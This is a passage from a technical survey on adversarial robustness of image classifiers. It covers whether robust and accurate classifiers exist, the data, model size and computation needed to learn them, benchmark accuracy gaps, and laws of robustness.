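Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists if classes are far enough apart. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Some classifier then labels every input correctly, even after any change of up to r.

The proof constructs such a classifier, which measures an altered input's distance to each class and returns the label of the nearest. The original input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still returns the correct label. The midpoint argument of Leino and colleagues shows that no such classifier exists if two classes are closer than 2r.

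Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four image datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Data | Budget ε | Required distance 2ε | Closest training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
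| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two collections. All the distances exceed 2ε, so they concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurements don't support a conclusion that strong. The theorem applies to every image that could occur, but the table covers only images that someone collected. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, so it is large for almost any two photographs.

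The task from Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from it, the two closest inputs with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, over thirty times the required 0.12. Yet no classifier for that task can be both 99 percent accurate and more than 19 percent robust. Yang and colleagues are right that the task is not r-separated, because normally distributed coordinates are unbounded, so inputs with opposite labels can lie arbitrarily close together. But a sample of realistic size would not show this. They acknowledge that a conclusion about new images requires assuming that the sample represents the whole distribution, and their argument depends mostly on that assumption.

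Human vision is better evidence that a good robust classifier exists, and Nakkiran relies on it. People recognise photographs accurately and barely notice changes of a few brightness levels. But this does not prove that a perfect classifier exists at 8/255, because people in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues could not recover the original label of some attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues add that ordinary networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

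### A classifier that exists but that training does not find

Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images themselves to check that standard architectures can represent a robust and accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled 100.00 percent of the test images correctly without an attack and 99.99 percent under attack at 0.031. A standard architecture can therefore be both robust and accurate on those 10,000 images, but the experiment did not test the network on images it had not seen.

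An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84 percent of unchanged training images and about 93 percent of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.51 and 43.51 percent. The network had learned to be robust around its training images, but this robustness mostly did not carry over to new ones.

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the difference with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised test accuracy under attack from 48.58 to 52.32 percent. Clean accuracy hardly changed and was 84.69 percent with dropout, compared with 93.87 percent for an ordinary network with dropout. On SVHN, dropout with β = 3 brought clean accuracy to within about 2.6 percentage points of the ordinary network's.

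*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) distinguishes between whether a robust classifier exists and whether it can be learned, in a theorem called "No Free Robustness". The theorem describes a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy. A learner can also easily find a linear classifier with 100 percent clean accuracy, because the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. Neither fact implies that a learner can find the robust classifier from data.

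### How correct training data can do harm

Limited data can reduce accuracy even when a simple, perfectly robust rule exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

Suppose an input has three numbers, a, b and c, and the correct output is 4a + 4c. Adding the same amount to a and b while subtracting it from c never changes the correct output, so the true rule is robust to such changes. The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), with output 4. It chooses the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares, as learners with more weights than data often do. These weights are 0, 0 and 4.

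If we add an altered version of that example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 4, the smallest weights that fit both examples are 2, 2 and 4. The weight on a has improved, but the weight on b, which should be 0, is now wrong. If a and b vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on unchanged inputs rises from 16 to 44, even though the true rule fits the added example.

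The harm arises because the learner favours small weights regardless of how much each input varies. Raghunathan and colleagues correct for this with robust self-training, an existing method that trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on those inputs and the original data. In the small example, this keeps the robustness constraint but penalises departures from the ordinary model according to how much they change predictions on typical inputs. The weights on a and b become about 3.6 and 0.4, and the error falls to 1.5, below the original 16. They prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model's error never exceeds the ordinary model's, and its robust error is equally low.

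On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, the results were less complete:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

Robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models without the unlabelled images, and 4.6 points less accurate when both kinds of model could use them. For rotations and shifts, robust training did not lower clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image gave 95.0 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for ordinary training, and adding self-training raised the robust model's accuracy to 95.8 percent.

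It is unclear whether the remaining loss would vanish with unlimited data, and the two teams' experiments seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Both could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which a weak adversary produces that pattern, while a strong one causes a permanent loss.

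### How far the ideal boundary has to move

The small example has a finite list of weights, whereas *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows classifiers of any shape. Its theorem for tasks with two labels compares the ideal classifier, which gives every input its more likely label, with a classifier that minimises robust risk at budget ε. The distance between the two is the farthest that any point in one classifier's region for label 1 lies from the other's region, within a fixed bounded part of the space.

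This distance is at most of order √ε if the ideal boundary may have corners, and of order ε if it is smooth. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The result holds for every norm, though "smooth" has to be defined to suit the norm.

The square root comes from weighing two effects. Suppose the robust classifier's region bulges a distance D past the ideal boundary. Cutting off the bulge corrects answers that were wrong by a margin proportional to D, but reshaping the boundary exposes more inputs to attack, which adds a penalty proportional to ε/D. Cutting is worthwhile once D² exceeds some multiple of ε, so the best robust classifier has no bulge larger than about √ε. A smooth boundary leaves room for a much wider cut, which lowers the penalty to a multiple of ε.

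The theorem requires that the density of inputs with each label vary continuously, that no part of the space be empty, and that near the ideal boundary the more likely label's advantage grow at least in proportion to distance from that boundary. Both labels are then equally likely at the boundary. The separated classes that Yang and colleagues studied have an empty gap between them, so the two existence results cover different kinds of data.

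The theorem is also compatible with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem describes what happens as ε shrinks while the data stay fixed, with constants that depend on the data and the dimension, whereas the example needs a budget of at least 2η. The example's result holds for any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one about linear classifiers.

Those constants also limit how useful the theorem is for photographs. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so the dimension times a budget of 8/255 is 96, while colour values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound is useless at that budget. It is still much better than the previous bound, which was of order ε to the power 1/(d + 2) in d dimensions. At CIFAR-10's dimension and budget, that expression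 is 0.999, and shrinking the budget barely changes it.

### Moving a boundary and losing accuracy

Moving the decision boundary lowers clean accuracy only if some inputs lie between its old and new positions. Accuracy on those inputs falls by the difference between the probability of the ideal label and that of the label the model now assigns.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an input x has the label "high" with probability x. The ideal boundary is at 0.5 and gives 75 percent accuracy. Moving it to 0.55 changes the answer on 5 percent of inputs but lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, because the two labels are almost equally likely in that band. If every input in the band were certain to be "high", the same move would lower accuracy by five points, and if the band contained no inputs, accuracy would not change. In high dimension, a thin band around a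 boundary can contain most of the inputs, so moving the boundary even slightly can greatly reduce accuracy.

The theorem does not bound robust accuracy at all. Inputs close to the boundary stay open to attack wherever it ends up.

For a classifier computed from samples, Morris and colleagues prove the same two rates with high probability, provided the number of samples is at least of order ε^(−Cd), where C is between 3/2 and 3. (ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first proof of a lemma that extends this part to norms such as ℓ∞.) Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof needs about 1,000 samples for a budget of ε = 0.1 in two dimensions if the boundary may have corners, and about 10,000 for the stronger rate with a smooth boundary. In ten dimensions, it needs about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smaller requirement is around 10 to the power 6,900. No image collection will ever be that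 large, but learning may not need as many samples as the proof does.

### When classes overlap

Some pictures have no certain label, such as a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog (Zhang and Sun, 2024). Even the ideal classifier therefore makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* uses this rate to derive an upper bound on robust accuracy.

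A classifier that is right on an input's whole perturbation set is also right on a random point from that set. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on data blurred by replacing every input with such a point. This blurring makes classes overlap more, which raises the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49 percent, and they report that the accuracy of the best certified methods rose from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023.

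The logic of the bound is sound, but its value depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. The images people have collected would give no such limit at the usual perturbation budgets. By the distances Yang and colleagues measured, blurred CIFAR-10 images from different classes would not overlap.

A limit on robust accuracy need not reduce clean accuracy. Suppose again that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but now every input above 0.5 is "high" and every other input is "low". With a budget of 0.1, blurring produces a Bayes error of 5 percent. The lowest possible robust risk is higher, at 20 percent, because an adversary chooses the most harmful point rather than a random one. Yet a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 achieves that robust risk and has perfect clean accuracy. Overlap forces a choice between the two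 kinds of accuracy only when the most accurate classifier and the most robust one differ, as they do in the example with weak features.

### The gap on current leaderboards

In April 2026, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, with 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the same network, scored 75.28 percent against AutoAttack but ranked second because an attack adapted to the filter reduced this to 73.10 percent. An early network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14 percent clean accuracy and 44.04 percent robust accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy have both improved since then, so the early networks were not at the limit of a fixed trade-off.

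The ordinary network on the same list has 94.78 percent clean accuracy, only 1.1 points more than the leader. Two entries in the top ten exceed that clean accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. Both reach about 95.2 percent, with robust accuracies of 69.71 and 68.06 percent. But the list's ordinary network is a weak baseline, since the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.50 percent.

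*VanillaBench*, released in July 2026, was designed to supply better comparisons. It takes 186 robust models from four RobustBench rankings and subtracts the clean accuracy of several ordinary models from theirs. The ordinary models include the best on record and one of the same architecture as the robust model, to separate the effect of robust training from that of an older or weaker design. The same-architecture comparison uses published results for that architecture for 90 models and for a related one for 94. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The gaps are averages in percentage points.

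| Ranking | Robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The figures from exact matches are safer, especially for CIFAR-100. On that dataset, *VanillaBench* puts the most robust model, which has 75.13 percent clean accuracy, 20.21 points below the substitute it is compared with. That implies a score of 95.34 percent for the substitute, the same accuracy given for its architecture on CIFAR-10. A more typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-100 comparison scores 80.75 percent, so the substitute's figure is probably a mistake.

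Even exact matches do not perfectly isolate the effect of robust training. Many robust models were trained on additional or generated images, while the ordinary results mostly come from the papers that introduced each architecture. The ImageNet comparison deliberately uses older training recipes for the ordinary networks, and newer recipes would probably widen the gap.

Averages over years of published models also understate what is possible now. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is on average 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, compared with 12.0 points for the whole ranking. On ImageNet, the most robust entry is a version of MeanSparse with 62.12 percent accuracy against AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 78.80 percent, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model's 91.00 percent. The AutoAttack figure may be somewhat too high, since an attack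 adapted to MeanSparse lowered the CIFAR-10 version's score.

### Where the gap comes from

Some of the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model comes from differences in architecture rather than from robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, comparing models with the same architecture reduces the average gap by more than a third, from 12.0 to 7.6 points.

Limited data explains much of the rest. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points by adding unlabelled images, and the leading RobustBench entries extend the same approach to tens or hundreds of millions of generated images. Yang and colleagues' networks also did far better under attack on training images than on new ones. Nakkiran's explanation fits the small MNIST network, but it is harder to test on CIFAR-10, where networks fit their attacked training images well and still fail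 on new ones.

Under the mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described, robustness would reduce accuracy no matter how much data or capacity the model had. The accuracy loss they measured grew with the perturbation budget, from 2.6 points at 2/255 to 12.6 at 8/255, as their theory suggests. But the same pattern would appear if robust classifiers were only harder to learn, and nobody has separated the two causes on photographs.

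Existing models limit how large any unavoidable loss of clean accuracy can be. Matching the leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy requires losing at most 5.8 points of clean accuracy relative to the best ordinary model, and reaching 69.71 percent robust accuracy requires losing at most 4.3 points. A classifier with 85 percent robust accuracy might have to lose more, but none exists to measure.

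Robust accuracy also falls short, as the leading CIFAR-10 network still fails on 26 percent of test images under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues traced about seven of those points to attacked images that no longer clearly show the original class, and overlap between classes explains at most that share. The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues would return the original labels for such images and count as perfectly robust, although people would no longer agree with those labels.

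## The data, model size and computation needed to learn a robust model

The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues is robust when classes lie far apart, but constructing it requires knowing every input that could occur, and a learner has only a sample. Even where a robust classifier exists, a learner may need more examples, a larger model or more computing time to find it than to find an ordinary one. In this section, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input.

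### One example for accuracy, more for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that is very easy to learn without an adversary. The two classes are clouds of normally distributed points centred at θ and −θ, and the learner doesn't know θ.

Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies a single example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small correct parts add up over the 10,000 coordinates, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one new input in 10,000.

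An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes up most of that sum. A typical input scores 10,000 and the adversary can remove about 10,200, so roughly half of all inputs fail. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise in the weights cancels, so the adversary can remove only about 3,800 and almost no input fails.

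Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so that one example still gives an ordinary error rate of at most 1 percent. For budgets ε up to ¼ that are not very small, the number of examples that robust learning needs then lies between

c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. Below the lower bound, the expected robust error of any learning algorithm is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost as bad as always giving the same answer. Unlimited computing time doesn't help.

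The extra examples do not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice for this task. This is consistent with the gains that Raghunathan and colleagues got from unlabelled photographs.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second task from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate, as in Nakkiran's example, can learn to be robust from a single example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network nearly matched the best robustness of the time at a budget of 0.1, with far fewer training images. Robustness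 results on MNIST were therefore a poor guide to results on photographs. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust accuracy kept rising with more training images after clean accuracy had levelled off.

### When minimising robust error fails

Training usually searches a fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design, for the one with the lowest robust error on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this search. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that even a perfect search can fail, however many examples it uses.

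Their result concerns classes of classifiers with finite VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to the points, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, v, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, the class of classifiers that label points on a line "high" above some threshold and "low" below it has v = 1. Any single point can get either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two points "high" and the larger one "low". In ordinary learning with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when v is finite, and it can be learned by choosing the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the sample.

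A small version of the construction that defeats this approach has 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with the correct label 1. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 everywhere except at 100 weak points, where it outputs −1. Each weak point is inside the perturbation set of a different input. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak point. Its VC dimension is only 1, because shattering two points would require two different classifiers that output −1 at the first point.

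Suppose that only 200 of the inputs, picked at random, can occur, and the learner sees 100 examples. The classifier whose weak points are all on the other 100 inputs has zero robust risk. But the learner cannot tell which unseen inputs can occur and which never do. Whichever classifier it picks from the class, on average at least 50 weak points fall on inputs that can occur, so the expected robust risk is at least 25 percent. The same argument works for larger samples if there are more inputs, and Montasser and colleagues combined infinitely many such classes into a single class for which no sample size is enough.

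An improper learner, which may return a classifier from outside the class, easily avoids this problem. At any point, at most one member of this class answers −1, so a majority vote of any three members is right on every allowed version of every input. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. But their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with v.

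### Binomial bagging

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed the exponential. For every class of VC dimension v, every perturbation set and every data distribution, their learner returns a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

robust risk ≤ R* + C · ( √(R* (v + log(1/δ)) / n) + (v + log(1/δ)) / n ).

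R* is the lowest robust risk that any member of the class can reach, and C is a fixed constant. If R* is zero, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/r examples are enough to reach a robust risk of r. In general, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/r² examples are enough to come within r of R*.

These rates are also the best possible for ordinary learning, apart from constants. Ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, so no bound that holds for all perturbation sets can improve on them. The 2019 bound multiplied v by the dual VC dimension v*, which is found by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. This factor can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for v = 10.

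Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reached the same rate for R* = 0 independently and slightly earlier. Both methods train many classifiers on parts of the sample and let them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call theirs binomial bagging:

1. Toss a coin for every training example and keep the examples that land heads.
2. Choose the member of the class with the lowest robust error on the kept examples.
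3. Repeat this for all 2ⁿ possible subsets, and label each new input by majority vote.

In the proof for R* = 0, we remove one of the n examples, hold the vote among classifiers trained on subsets of the rest, and check whether the vote is right on every allowed version of the removed example. We do this for each example in turn, and suppose that q of them fail this check. For each failed example, we fix one allowed version that the vote mislabels and call it the witness.

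For each failed example, at least half of the subsets that omit it must produce a classifier that mislabels the example's witness. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that mislabels the witness. Averaged over all subsets, the number of mislabeled witnesses is therefore at least q/4, so at least one subset in 16 must produce a classifier that mislabels q/5 or more.

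The VC dimension v limits how varied these errors can be. Of the 2^q conceivable patterns of right and wrong answers on q witnesses, the class can produce only some number M, which by Sauer's lemma is at most about (eq/v)^v. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors must come from at least a fraction 1/(16M) of all subsets.

But a classifier trained on an example is right on every allowed version of it. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples whose witnesses it gets wrong, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit that many specified examples. Hence

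2^(q/5) ≤ 16M.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q never exceeds 60v. For v = 1, M is at most q + 1 and the inequality already fails at q = 49.

A new input is statistically equivalent to a removed example, so the expected robust risk is at most about 60v/n. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is about 1 percent. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average, the learner repeats the procedure on longer and longer initial segments of the sample and takes a vote of the results.

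Even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets, but training on a random selection of subsets works nearly as well as training on all of them. Montasser's version draws random samples with replacement and needs a number of training runs of order v* + log(1/δ), all of which can run in parallel. For some classes, no learner can succeed with far fewer runs. Montasser shows that if a learner can use the training procedure only as a black box and runs it fewer than v* times, its robust risk can exceed 20 percent with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the number of examples. In ordinary learning, three runs and a vote are enough. The number of runs needed for robust learning is not always exponential in v, since v* equals v for linear classifiers.

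### No extra cost in the worst case, but some on easy data

This is consistent with the Gaussian task, in which robustness multiplied the number of examples by about √d, because the bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri covers the hardest distribution for a linear classifier. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of d + 1, so the bound is of order d examples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian task is much easier: ordinary learning needs only one example and robust learning about √d, which is still far below d.

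Robustness therefore doesn't raise the worst-case requirement, but it can remove much of the advantage of easy data. Photographs seem to be easy in this sense, because ordinary networks with millions of weights learn to classify new photographs from 50,000 examples. The theorem gives no reason to expect robust networks to do the same.

It gives no usable number for networks of that size either. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so 60v would be many times the number of training images.

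The learner also has to know U(x) because it trains on the allowed changes. A guarantee on robust risk does not cover every input.

Its benchmark is R*, the best robust risk in the class. If every member of the class fails on 40 percent of inputs under attack, the learner can fail on 40 percent too and still meet the benchmark. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, the lowest error rate possible without an adversary. It assumes that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. The worst-case gap to this benchmark is then the sum of a term that shrinks as data accumulate and a term that depends on the perturbation budget ε. In one simple case with two-dimensional inputs and n examples, the sum is of order 1/√n + ε. If ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the ε term is the larger one beyond about 10,000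 examples, and more data cannot reduce it.

The other gap is running time, because each run in binomial bagging has to minimise robust error exactly. The proof relies on each trained classifier being right on every allowed version of the examples kept for its run, and PGD cannot guarantee this for a large network. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce the large difference between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones.

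### The law of robustness

A model can also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits noisy data closely must either have very many parameters or change steeply somewhere. Let f be a model with p adjustable parameters that predicts a number yᵢ between −1 and 1 from each input xᵢ. Their law states that, with high probability over the data, every such model obeys

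if (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − γ, then Lip(f) ≥ c · (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The other symbols have these meanings:

- σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known, which no model can predict.
- γ is how far the model's average squared error on the training data lies below that level.
- Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f for changes measured in ℓ2 norm.
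- c is a constant that depends on how strongly the inputs concentrate.

The law assumes that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, the concentration property behind the sphere theorems, or is a mixture of distributions that do. It also assumes that no parameter is extremely large. Inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1, so a Lipschitz constant of order 1 counts as smooth.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 values each. If the law applied literally, a model would need on the order of 60,000 × 784, or 47 million, parameters to fit the labels smoothly with an error below the noise level. With a hundredth as many parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is ten times as high. With one parameter per image, which is roughly enough to fit the labels if smoothness doesn't matter, the bound is 28 times as high.

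The argument first bounds the probability that a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data, fits n random labels of 1 and −1. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, concentration keeps its output close to its mean on nearly all inputs, so it can be near 1 or near −1 on a large share of inputs, but not both. One of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the probability of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, ignoring logarithms. For any of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L has to be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law.

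Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. Random inputs in high dimension are far apart, so one can build a function by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training input. Storing the inputs and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. This function fits the training data smoothly but does not generalize, so a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs.

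The law also applies to pruned networks. If a network has only s nonzero weights, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The condition about noise matters more. Without noise, a small class might contain the true function, which could be perfectly smooth. The law also doesn't apply to a model that stops learning once its error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which stopping adversarial training early improved robustness. So the law explains why memorising noise smoothly takes many parameters, but it doesn't show that a robust classifier has to memorise noise.

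### Which dimension counts

Networks with far fewer than 47 million parameters are robust on MNIST. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension for d, meaning the number of ways in which the images really vary. Published estimates of this dimension for MNIST are slightly above 10. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, which is in the same region as the experimental results.

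They rightly call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images, while the law relates ℓ2 smoothness to training error. A range spanning a factor of ten is also a weak test.

For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of colour values and concluded that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion of robust networks at the time. But one estimate they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40, which, with 14 million images, would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters. Some of those networks may already have met that. A class of images that occupies a small region behaves as if it had more dimensions, so the true figure could lie anywhere in between. Until someone can measure the right dimension, we can't tell from the law whether today's networks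 are too small.

### Extensions of the law

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj first conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer and weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke's proof doesn't cover that case, because their count of distinct functions fails when weights have no limit. The law is false for networks with two hidden layers and unlimited weights.

In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear unit. Up to that factor, a network with m hidden units that fits n training examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m). Each ReLU unit puts a crease into the function along a flat surface, and creases along different surfaces cannot cancel each other. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L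 at a crease, so smoothness limits each unit's effect, whatever the weights. A smooth fit to MNIST would take about 60,000 hidden units with 784 incoming weights each, which again gives about 47 million weights.

Lipschitz constants are an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the scores changes the constants but not the labels. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. They consider classifiers with p parameters, n training examples and d input dimensions. They prove that if a classifier's training error is well below the lowest true error rate of any classifier in its class, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n and d is large. With about one parameter per example, inputs are therefore on average within order 1/√d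 of the decision boundary. Keeping the distance constant as d grows requires on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had boundaries further from the data.

The requirement of nd parameters depends on strong concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens this assumption to exponential concentration, which allows unusual inputs to be much more common. The same bound on the Lipschitz constant holds as long as p, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61n. For MNIST, nd is 784n, and in that range the bound falls to order n√d/p. It therefore shows only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters, or 1.7 million instead of 47 million. For very large classes, Peter gives distributions on which this weaker bound is tight.

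Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for bounded data without assuming concentration. This leaves open whether on the order of n parameters could be enough. How much larger a smooth model has to be therefore depends on the data distribution, and nobody knows which of these conditions photographs meet.

It is also unclear how the law relates to robust accuracy, which Bubeck and Sellke called a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the input dimension. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so the bound hardly grows with the sample size.

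Having enough parameters does not make a model robust either. Peter cites an analysis by Bombari and others in which models that train only the last layer, on top of random features, stay fragile at every size.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

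Researchers have argued that a shortage of data is not what limits robust learning. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, comparing them all on a sample of order log N is enough to find a good one. Even 2^d candidates need only order d examples, though comparing them all takes time exponential in d.

They then constructed a task that no algorithm, at least in one broad family, can learn to solve robustly much faster. Inputs from both classes look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where the classes lie far apart. Along those directions, the distributions match the Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments, so simple statistics do not reveal the directions. A linear classifier can separate the classes using another signal, but small changes to the input make it misclassify.

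The family consists of statistical-query algorithms, which don't use individual examples. Instead, each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks, fits this description. To learn a robust classifier for the task, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if the answers are exponentially precise. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but the result doesn't apply to other kinds of algorithm.

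Cryptography gives results that hold for every efficient algorithm. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) combines secret keys with error-correcting codes, which store a message so that it can be recovered after some bits flip. In a simplified version, each input contains a random string, stored in such a code, and one extra bit that gives the label. The label is a function of the string and a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the label quickly, but to anyone else it looks random.

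The extra bit gives perfect accuracy only until an adversary flips it, as in Nakkiran's example of a hard-to-compute label. But here an efficient robust classifier exists, because a classifier with the key built in can still decode the string and quickly recompute the label. In the construction of Degwekar and colleagues, this classifier withstands flips of up to an eighth of the bits.

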